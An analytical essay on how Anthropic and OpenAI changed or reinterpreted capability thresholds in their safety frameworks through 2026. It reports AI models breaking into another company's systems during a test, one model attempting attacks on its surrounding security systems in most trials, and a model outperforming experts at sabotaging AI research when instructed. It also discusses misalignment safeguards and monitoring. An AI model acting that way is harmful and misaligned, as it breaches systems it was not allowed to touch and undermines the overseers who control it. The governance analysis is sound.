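Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The policy sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and ties each one to safeguards. At first, it grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that reached certain thresholds needed ASL-3, which combines measures against misuse with a security standard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead pairs each threshold with Anthropic's own plans and with stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

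The board approves each change, and the company publishes a changelog. Anthropic (2026) also keeps the old versions on its updates page, some with the edits marked. This is close to an append-only record, but the company rarely reports in the entries what it had seen in its tests when it made a change. Readers have to work that out from other documents, and sometimes they can't.

In the table below, a looser threshold is one that is harder for a model to reach.

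| Version | Change | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Autonomy threshold became a checkpoint | Looser | No published result had crossed it |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Weapons threshold added, AI research threshold split | Mixed | Seven weeks before ASL-3 was first activated |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security requirement narrowed | Looser | Eight days before ASL-3 was first activated |
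| 3.0, February 2026 | Two AI research thresholds became one | Looser | Two weeks after an unwelcome result |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Doubled progress defined | Looser on one reading | Unclear |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Novel weapons threshold reworded | Mixed | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Second baseline added for AI research | Looser | Shortly before an unwelcome result |

### From autonomy threshold to checkpoint

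Under the 2023 policy, a model needed ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and adapt without human help, measured by a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, stayed below that threshold. But critics objected that Anthropic's report on the model treated 50% as an early-warning line, set below the level of ability that would require ASL-3. A model that crossed it would then face more tests, instead of the stronger safeguards the policy had called for. If the critics were right, Anthropic had reinterpreted the threshold without changing the policy's text.

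Anthropic's later account supports the critics, although a policy that looks for "early signs" of an ability already provides a kind of warning. Version 2.0 turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads to further tests, which Anthropic contrasts with "triggering higher safety standards automatically". There would have been little to change if the threshold had only ever been a warning.

Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought these abilities called for ASL-3. The original number was therefore a tuned tolerance. No published result had crossed it, so the amendment didn't clear any model known to be blocked. Outsiders can't tell whether an unreleased model was close to the threshold.

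Anthropic also disclosed four departures from the first policy. It had replaced the registered autonomy tasks without the policy amendment this arguably required. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as step-by-step reasoning, and one set wasn't designed to establish the required safety margin. The company judged the risk minimal in every case. It began tracking the missing techniques, but for the other three departures it revised the rule, for example by doubling the time between evaluations to six months. A policy for future models has to be open to amendment, unlike the plan for a finished study, but all three revisions reduced the company's obligations.

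Version 2.0 also stopped naming the tests in advance. Instead, Anthropic would have to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Those are real problems, but the change left thresholds described in words, with no registered score, and most of the later disputes are about what those words mean.

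### A security requirement narrowed just before it applied

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It also split the AI research threshold in two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, applies to models that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and the higher one applies to models that could dramatically accelerate AI development. Nothing published suggests that a test result depended on either change.

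The same version dropped Anthropic's commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. Anthropic said it did this because thresholds don't fall naturally into levels. But seven weeks later, on 22 May, it activated ASL-3 for the first time, and the old commitment would have required it to have defined the ASL-4 evaluations by then.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May. It changed a security requirement but not the capability thresholds, which determine which models need that protection. Previously, the only insiders that the ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days after it took effect, Anthropic activated ASL-3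 with the release of Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the weapons threat came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model. For AI R&D-4, the main danger was sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, raised the possibility that the company had not been complying with the old requirement. He also said there could be an innocent explanation. For example, the exclusion might have been badly drafted, and staff might have noticed only when they had to show that they met the requirement.

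Anthropic's argument is about the threats, not its own security, so it could have made the same argument months earlier. The timing doesn't make the argument wrong, just as revision C isn't wrong merely because the team found the typing error after its model failed. But the public record doesn't show whether Anthropic's security would have met the old wording. Anthropic could have removed much of the doubt by publishing an assessment of its security under both wordings.

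### Two AI research thresholds become one

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both AI research thresholds with one. A model would cross it if it could take over all the work of big, leading groups of researchers, or speed that work up dramatically. Anthropic described dramatic acceleration as two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year.

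A model that could replace every junior researcher but no senior ones would have crossed the old AI R&D-4 threshold, but it would cross the new one only if it also sped up progress dramatically. This is the clearest case among Anthropic's changes of a threshold being loosened after an unwelcome result.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. The rewrite therefore dropped the commitment, described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, to pause if safeguards weren't ready. Competition may be a reason to promise fewer safeguards, but it doesn't affect how capable a model must be to be dangerous.

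A better defence is that Anthropic had found Opus 4.6 to be below the old threshold, so the model was not formally blocked. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, and Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 without waiting for a crossing. The table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also has a separate row for sabotage, which covers models with only moderate autonomy if the company relies on them heavily. Much of the work AI R&D-4 would have required therefore continued.

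But the new approach didn't make the judgment less subjective. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research. It found that the report's staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

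By August, AI R&D-4 would have been even harder to rule out. The commentator Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a substantial number of Anthropic's engineers thought models might fully replace junior staff within several months. To test whether a model could replace all its researchers, Anthropic has the model look for the causes of problems that staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a full substitute, and its best internal model scored 62.8%.

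### What has to double?

Readers of version 3.0 pointed out that its AI research threshold could refer to AI doubling either the pace at which models improve or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April 2026, specified the pace of improvement.

The difference is large because gains in AI multiply. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a combined ninefold gain. Fitting two years of such progress into one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Researchers who work twice as fast won't necessarily double the pace of progress, since they may still have to wait for experiments to run.

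Anthropic's heaviest internal users had already estimated, at the median, that an earlier model doubled their productivity. People tend to overestimate such gains, but if the threshold referred to productivity, the company might already have met it. Version 3.1 ruled out that reading. The company probably never meant it that way, since version 3.0 referred to years of AI progress, not hours of work.

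Anthropic wrote on its updates page that the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance, but it referred to "some substantive changes" in the changelog. One of these was the baseline for judging progress. Version 3.0 compared progress with the period from 2018 to 2024, while version 3.1 compared it with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Outsiders can at least try to measure progress in a past period, but they can't observe what would have happened without AI.

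The company then applied the new definition to its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*. The public record doesn't show whether early results from that model influenced the wording.

### A narrower route to a less extreme weapon

Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

| | Version 3.1 | From version 3.3 |
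|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts | Substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| Potential harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Compared with | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The first change loosens the threshold. A model that made an expert team much faster, but couldn't replace a specialist the team lacked, might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. The second change tightens it, because a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 now counts. The fixed comparison with 2023 also makes the threshold stricter than a comparison with the latest models would. If a developer compared each model only with the one before, it could find only a small improvement each time and never conclude that a model had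 crossed the threshold.

Anthropic wrote that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz thinks it is reasonable to treat a model replacing scarce experts as the main scenario, but worries that the company will now look only at that one. According to the policy, though, scarce expertise is currently the primary barrier to developing such weapons. If that is right, models that help in other ways matter less, though they could still benefit a team that already has its specialist.

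The changelog doesn't list any test results that prompted the revision, so outsiders can't tell whether a model was close to the old threshold, or whether any model would be judged differently under the new wording.

### A second baseline, and a figure of 1.97

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, revised the AI research threshold again. Progress still had to be twice as fast as expected without AI's help, but it also had to be twice as fast as the company's best sustained rate without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. The trend also had to seem "likely" to produce even greater acceleration, whereas previously it only had to seem that it "could".

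Suppose the pace of progress has been steady for years and would now halve without AI, but AI tools keep it steady. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, which meets the threshold in version 3.1, but no faster than before, so it does not meet the one in version 3.4. Anthropic gave a case like this as its reason for the change. It wanted the threshold to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own development, and steady progress is little sign of one.

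The reason for the change is good, and Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse "but fine". The timing is more awkward, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. The report concludes that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of 2, and it discloses the changes to both the AI research and the weapons thresholds.

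*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR read the private version and calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version as saying "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", though the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

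METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

Nobody outside the company knows whether it had these estimates when it approved version 3.4. If it wanted to put the threshold out of reach, it failed, because a week later METR still thought the models might have crossed it. The company also let METR review the private report. The policy requires such a review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, or at the request of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board consults on policy changes. Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not requested one.

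The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no significance of its own. The August report, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, describes the most acute form of the threat as a gain of 1,000 to 10 billion times in a year, far more than the 81 times in the policy's example of doubled progress. Anthropic regards doubling as a possible early warning of that threat. The threshold of 2 is therefore a tuned tolerance, and a result of 1.97 gives the company little reason to feel reassured.

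Mowshowitz accepts that companies should sometimes be able to relax their rules, because otherwise they would avoid setting strict ones. But he thinks they should need much stronger reasons than they do now, especially when a threshold is about to matter. He expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the result.

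### Anthropic declares a threshold met

In November 2026, Anthropic did the opposite and declared its AI research threshold met before it had observed a model crossing it.

METR had just published a larger study, for which its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing employees about 15 times and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that, on tasks with clear specifications, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On a combined index of benchmark scores, METR estimated the rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates from other reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because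 Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.18. By this rough calculation, progress was about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which is less than the doubling in the threshold. The same calculation gives about 2.06 at the top of METR's interval. It assumes that AI contributed nothing during the earlier period. If AI did contribute then, the true ratio would be higher.

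Not everyone at METR found it hard to judge whether the threshold had been crossed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the study and the policy and thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. The public can't easily judge who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

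Anthropic announced its decision in an amended prospectus for investors. According to Zinner, the first version, filed on 26 October, warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November the company admitted that this had already occurred, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. This is compatible with the previous day's statement, which was about a single model rather than the direction of the company's research.

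Anthropic didn't have to change its policy to do this, because the threshold has covered a doubling that the company can "observe or expect" since version 3.1. Including expected doublings makes sense for a danger that could grow quickly. Benchmark scores only reflect past research, so if the company waited for them, its safeguards could arrive too late.

But Anthropic hasn't said publicly which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them, and its forecasts for them were among the material METR couldn't publish. Outsiders can't check the November decision or whether Anthropic should have made it earlier. In July, with an estimate of 1.97 and AI already speeding up its research, Anthropic had some reason to expect a doubling, even if it thought the estimate was probably too high.

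The declaration is still more credible than loosening the threshold late would be, because it brought the company new obligations. The policy's plan for this threshold includes logging all critical AI development work, using AI to search the logs for security threats, and publishing risk reports for outside review. Anthropic may also have had a legal motive, since a company that sells shares can be sued for leaving a known risk out of its prospectus.

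Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Version 3.4 commits the company to delays only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, so crossing the threshold doesn't by itself require a pause.

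## How have OpenAI and other developers changed or reinterpreted their capability thresholds?

OpenAI has rewritten its safety framework less often than Anthropic. It published the first version, which it called "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023), in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. No third version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Disputes since the second version have mostly been about how OpenAI interprets it. In the clearest case, OpenAI announced a looser interpretation of a rule on the day it released the first model that triggered that rule.

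### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningfully helps a novice create a known threat | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
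| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a skilled mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

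A High model needs strong security while OpenAI develops it. In the first two areas, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. High cybersecurity ability also requires safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their work.

OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model. In 2025 it had not specified those safeguards, so its rule was to "halt further development" of any such model until it had. It expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

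To rate a model, OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance, then weighs all the evidence. The pass marks are tuned tolerances. On one biology test, for example, the mark is 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores.

### Persuasion leaves the framework

The first version of the framework also tracked persuasion, and it rated risks at four levels, from low to critical. OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. Under the old rules, OpenAI could release a model rated medium but not one still rated high after safeguards, so a rise of one level in persuasion could have blocked a release. The April 2025 revision removed persuasion and the low and medium levels.

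OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't fit its criteria, particularly its definition of severe harm. It thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

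Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the old Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, and that society could not contain such a model. Mowshowitz accepted that other teams could handle medium risks, but argued that a company has to track a danger long before it becomes a problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay otherwise critical of the revision, supported removing persuasion because its writer worried more about models deceiving people than about models changing their views.

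OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same document that removed persuasion, so we can't tell from them whether it would have made the same choice if its models had scored low. It could also have taken the milder step of moving persuasion to its new list of "research categories", which it would keep studying without setting High and Critical thresholds. It did this with nuclear and radiological risks. But no model was blocked, and OpenAI announced and explained the change. That makes the change less serious than revision D, which would drop "ambiguous" requests from the chat model's test so that the model passes.

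OpenAI said it removed the Low and Medium levels because they had played no practical part in its work. The levels may still have helped outsiders, who could see that a model was getting closer to High when it moved to Medium.

The revision also added a clause letting OpenAI relax its requirements in an area where another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI reasoned that such a release could make the world more dangerous and reduce how much of that danger its own safeguards could prevent.

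OpenAI wrote this clause in advance, so it can't be accused of inventing the exception after a bad result. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the clause, partly because it might help the company admit that its safeguards were inadequate, but did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its competitors. The company would judge for itself whether it had met each condition. The clause also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards without learning anything new about its own model, much as Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause because of competition.

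### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing condition

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and rated it High for cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, it was also the first to pass all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, and gave the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

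The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measures with a test called CVE-Bench. The older model scored 87% and the new one 90%. The test had 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the gap was about 3 attempts in 102, which could easily be chance. The new model's other gains were clearer. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

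The High rating appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring of internal use would not suffice for a formal report on such safeguards, because the company reviewed the model's actions only afterwards and so could not prevent harm. But in a note, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

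| | Framework, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When safeguards against misalignment apply | High cybersecurity ability and large-scale internal use | Only if the model also has long-range autonomy |
| Where "in conjunction with" autonomy appears | In the description of the risk | In the condition for requiring safeguards |
| What a lack of autonomy does | Provides one way to meet the requirement | Removes the requirement |

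The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, which a new California law required it to follow. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company denied this. OpenAI said the model had shown no long-range autonomy on substitute tests, and that its experts and internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

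OpenAI's reading has some support. The framework describes a model that could escape the company's controls if it had both abilities, and safeguards against that danger would be of little use for a model that lacked one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written ten months before the dispute, had already said that the safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy and that this was "not clear". So the company didn't invent the ambiguity to release GPT-5.3-Codex, although it could have noticed it earlier.

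The text still favours the critics. The list of requirements limits some safeguards to external release and others to large-scale internal use, but it doesn't mention autonomy. This suggests that autonomy wasn't meant to be a condition. An appendix also lists lack of autonomy among the claims a developer can use to show that a model is safe from misalignment. That claim would be almost useless on OpenAI's reading, because a model without autonomy would never have to meet the requirement.

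The two readings differ in how they treat inconclusive evidence. On the literal reading, OpenAI could have used the model without further safeguards if tests showed that it lacked autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, it needed the safeguards only once there was evidence of autonomy, and the company acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. For cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI had treated being unable to rule out an ability as enough for a High rating.

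Some evidence in the system card pointed towards autonomy. The US government's AI testing centre found that the model kept making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, reported that the model outperformed human experts at sabotaging AI research when told to do so, and warned that such gains may weaken arguments that a model is safe because it is incapable of causing harm. But Apollo's tasks were short and took place in a simple simulation, and the model rarely deceived anyone unprompted, so the actual danger may well have been small.

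This is a reinterpretation, since OpenAI changed what the rule required without changing its text. The company disclosed the change, which allowed others to object, but only on the day of release and in a report on a single model, where someone who consulted only the framework wouldn't find it. OpenAI also had time to settle the question earlier. In December 2025 it was already assuming that new models could be High, according to *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg news item (Coulton, 2025).

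Earlier documents would help here, as they would with revision C, the corrected harm budget. OpenAI could have published drafts or meeting notes from 2025 showing that it had always meant the safeguards to depend on autonomy. Without them, outsiders have to rely on the company's own account.

### Had a model already reached Critical?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, and the other was unreleased. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought the models had met the definition of Critical, in which case the framework would have required OpenAI to halt their development.

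Johnston thought the phrase "of all severity levels" might mean that the models had not reached Critical. They had exploited previously unknown flaws, but the threshold might require more serious ones, such as a flaw that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. Even so, the models could still meet a second criterion, which doesn't mention severity, if they carried out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The framework doesn't define how new the attack must be or how well defended the target must be.

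OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical, and said it was reviewing the incident. Johnston also returned to the February dispute. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so even under OpenAI's interpretation they seemed to need safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools.

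### Astra and the halt

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, another unreleased model, which was not involved in the July incident. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and allowed the rest to continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

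OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the company's first pause in development over safety, and notes that the framework had committed it to pausing at Critical. But OpenAI later said the pause followed the July incident, so it isn't clear that the threshold caused it. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August, but continued smaller ones.

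Whether this was the halt the framework required depends on what counts as reaching Critical. OpenAI could argue that on 7 August it only suspected Astra had reached Critical, and that it immediately specified stricter controls, so work that met them could continue. In February, however, it had treated a model as High because it could not rule out that rating. If it had applied the same standard to Astra, the halt would have covered all of the model's development from 7 August until OpenAI had specified safeguards for Critical models.

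OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI applied its rules more strictly here than in February. It could have used the words "of all severity levels" to argue that these results fell short of the threshold.

In the same statement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra had refused 91.5% of harmful requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests designed to draw models into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with tighter limits on access to the model's most advanced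 cybersecurity abilities.

The framework never prohibited releasing a Critical model with sufficient safeguards, so the release didn't require a looser threshold. But OpenAI didn't define what counted as sufficient until it already had a model awaiting release. Suppose the chat model's team had registered that more than 10 failures would block a release "until we decide what else is needed", and then made that decision after seeing 14. The team would have followed its rule, but nobody could have used the rule to judge in advance how hard the block would be to lift.

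OpenAI's framework calls for a pass mark for each safeguard. The company published Astra's 91.5% refusal rate without saying in that statement what mark it had set, or when. Readers can see that Astra did much better than Sol, but not whether it met the mark OpenAI had set for a Critical model.

### A rewrite that has not appeared

On 18 August, OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new version will cover safeguards throughout training as well as deployment.

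OpenAI had expected to make this update before any model reached Critical, but it didn't. In May, it had published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws, but OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for arguing that a training run is safe and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release.

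OpenAI's requirements have become stricter in practice. Since the summer it has isolated risky work from the internet and demanded stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. It also monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

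These changes made OpenAI's own work slower and more expensive, which is the opposite of what people usually suspect of late revisions. But without a new version of the framework, outsiders can't tell which changes the company must keep. They also can't tell whether the rewrite will keep the requirement to halt development at Critical, or whether it will adopt February's reading of the rule on misalignment, which OpenAI promised to make more explicit in future versions.

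OpenAI could record such decisions as it makes them. The system card for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) lists later changes by date, including a 22 September note that OpenAI had updated some of the alignment tests. A similar entry in the framework in February would have shown readers the new interpretation beside the original rule.

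## Who should approve a change to a threshold that was also a public commitment?

When a developer publishes a threshold, other people start to rely on it. Customers sign contracts based on it, and critics turn their attention elsewhere. A late change can then both weaken the evidence that a model is safe and break a promise. A statistician can judge how much weaker the evidence is, but can't release the developer from the promise.

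### Weak evidence and broken promises

A change can have either fault without the other. Suppose the chat model's team told nobody else about its 2% limit and raised it to 3% after seeing 14 failures, as in revision B. Nobody outside the team was relying on the old limit, so the team broke no promise. But the model's pass is very weak evidence, because the team chose the new limit to fit the result.

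Suppose instead that the team published the 2% limit. A school expects its pupils to send 1,000 harmful requests a year, so it plans for about 20 harmful answers and signs up. A week before the test, the team raises the limit to 3%. Nobody has any results yet, so the team can't have fitted the new limit to them, and the new test has a known false-pass rate. But the school may now get 30 harmful answers a year, and it wasn't asked about the change.

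The team could fix the problem with its evidence by testing the model on new requests, but the school would still need to hear about the change in time to object or cancel. Even if the school consented, 14 failures would be just as poor a result.

What the team promised also matters, as Revision C, the corrected harm budget, shows. If the team had published its cap of 600 harmful answers a month, a 3% limit on 20,000 harmful requests would keep that promise exactly. But if it had published only the 2% limit, the school would be worse off even though the correction is right. Outsiders can much more easily tell whether a change corrects an error or backs away from a commitment when the developer publishes the calculation along with the number.

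### Is a late change bad by default?

Anthropic narrowed a security requirement eight days before it first applied. Ryan Greenblatt criticized the company for this, which led to an exchange about late changes in general. His argument has four steps.

1. Outsiders can read a published policy and press the company to improve it before it applies.
2. They need time to do this.
3. A change made just before the policy applies leaves them too little time.
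4. A company that substantially weakens its policy at that point has therefore, by default, done something somewhat bad, especially if it doesn't explain the change well.

One reply to Greenblatt tried out a case for the other side.

1. Developers often understand a risk better as it gets closer.
2. Better understanding sometimes shows that a lower bar would be safe enough.
3. Even developers without any bias will therefore sometimes lower a bar late.
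4. Under a voluntary policy, each developer acts on its own judgement of what is safe. The policy is valuable mainly because it shows outsiders how the developer is thinking, and it offers less assurance than people suppose.

These conclusions are compatible. Greenblatt accepts that a reasonable company will sometimes weaken a policy late. The reply concedes that a biased company would do the same and that outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart. It treats this as a reason to prefer binding rules, but warns that people may delay those rules by acting as though voluntary policies were already binding.

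The reply's weak point is its second step. Better understanding should sometimes show that a bar is too low, so unbiased developers would sometimes tighten their rules late too. Of the seven Anthropic revisions described earlier, five loosened a requirement on at least one reading, two were mixed, and none only tightened requirements. This record makes Greenblatt's default look reasonable, though it doesn't prove bias, because a company that deliberately starts with cautious rules will mostly loosen them as it learns.

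The reply's fourth step also supports Greenblatt's position more than it weakens it. If a policy is valuable because it shows outsiders what the developer thinks, they have to see the policy before the developer acts on it. The reply ends with a compromise along these lines, in which policies would explain how the company may change them and might set a period for public comment before a change takes effect. It suggests that even a short period would be worth something.

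A 30-day comment period on Anthropic's change of 14 May 2025 would have ended on 13 June. The company activated the new safeguards on 22 May, so it would have had to meet the old wording for 22 days or release Claude Opus 4 later. That is a real drawback, though a modest one if the company already met the old wording. A comment period would not have given anyone a veto, but it would have forced Anthropic to say whether it met the old requirement.

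### The commitment to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. This decision was almost entirely about whether to keep a promise, because Anthropic's reason was competition rather than any finding that its models were safer than it had thought.

The commitment always had an exception. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people nevertheless thought the commitment was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. The exception only partly excuses the company, because a promise can include what the promiser knowingly lets others believe.

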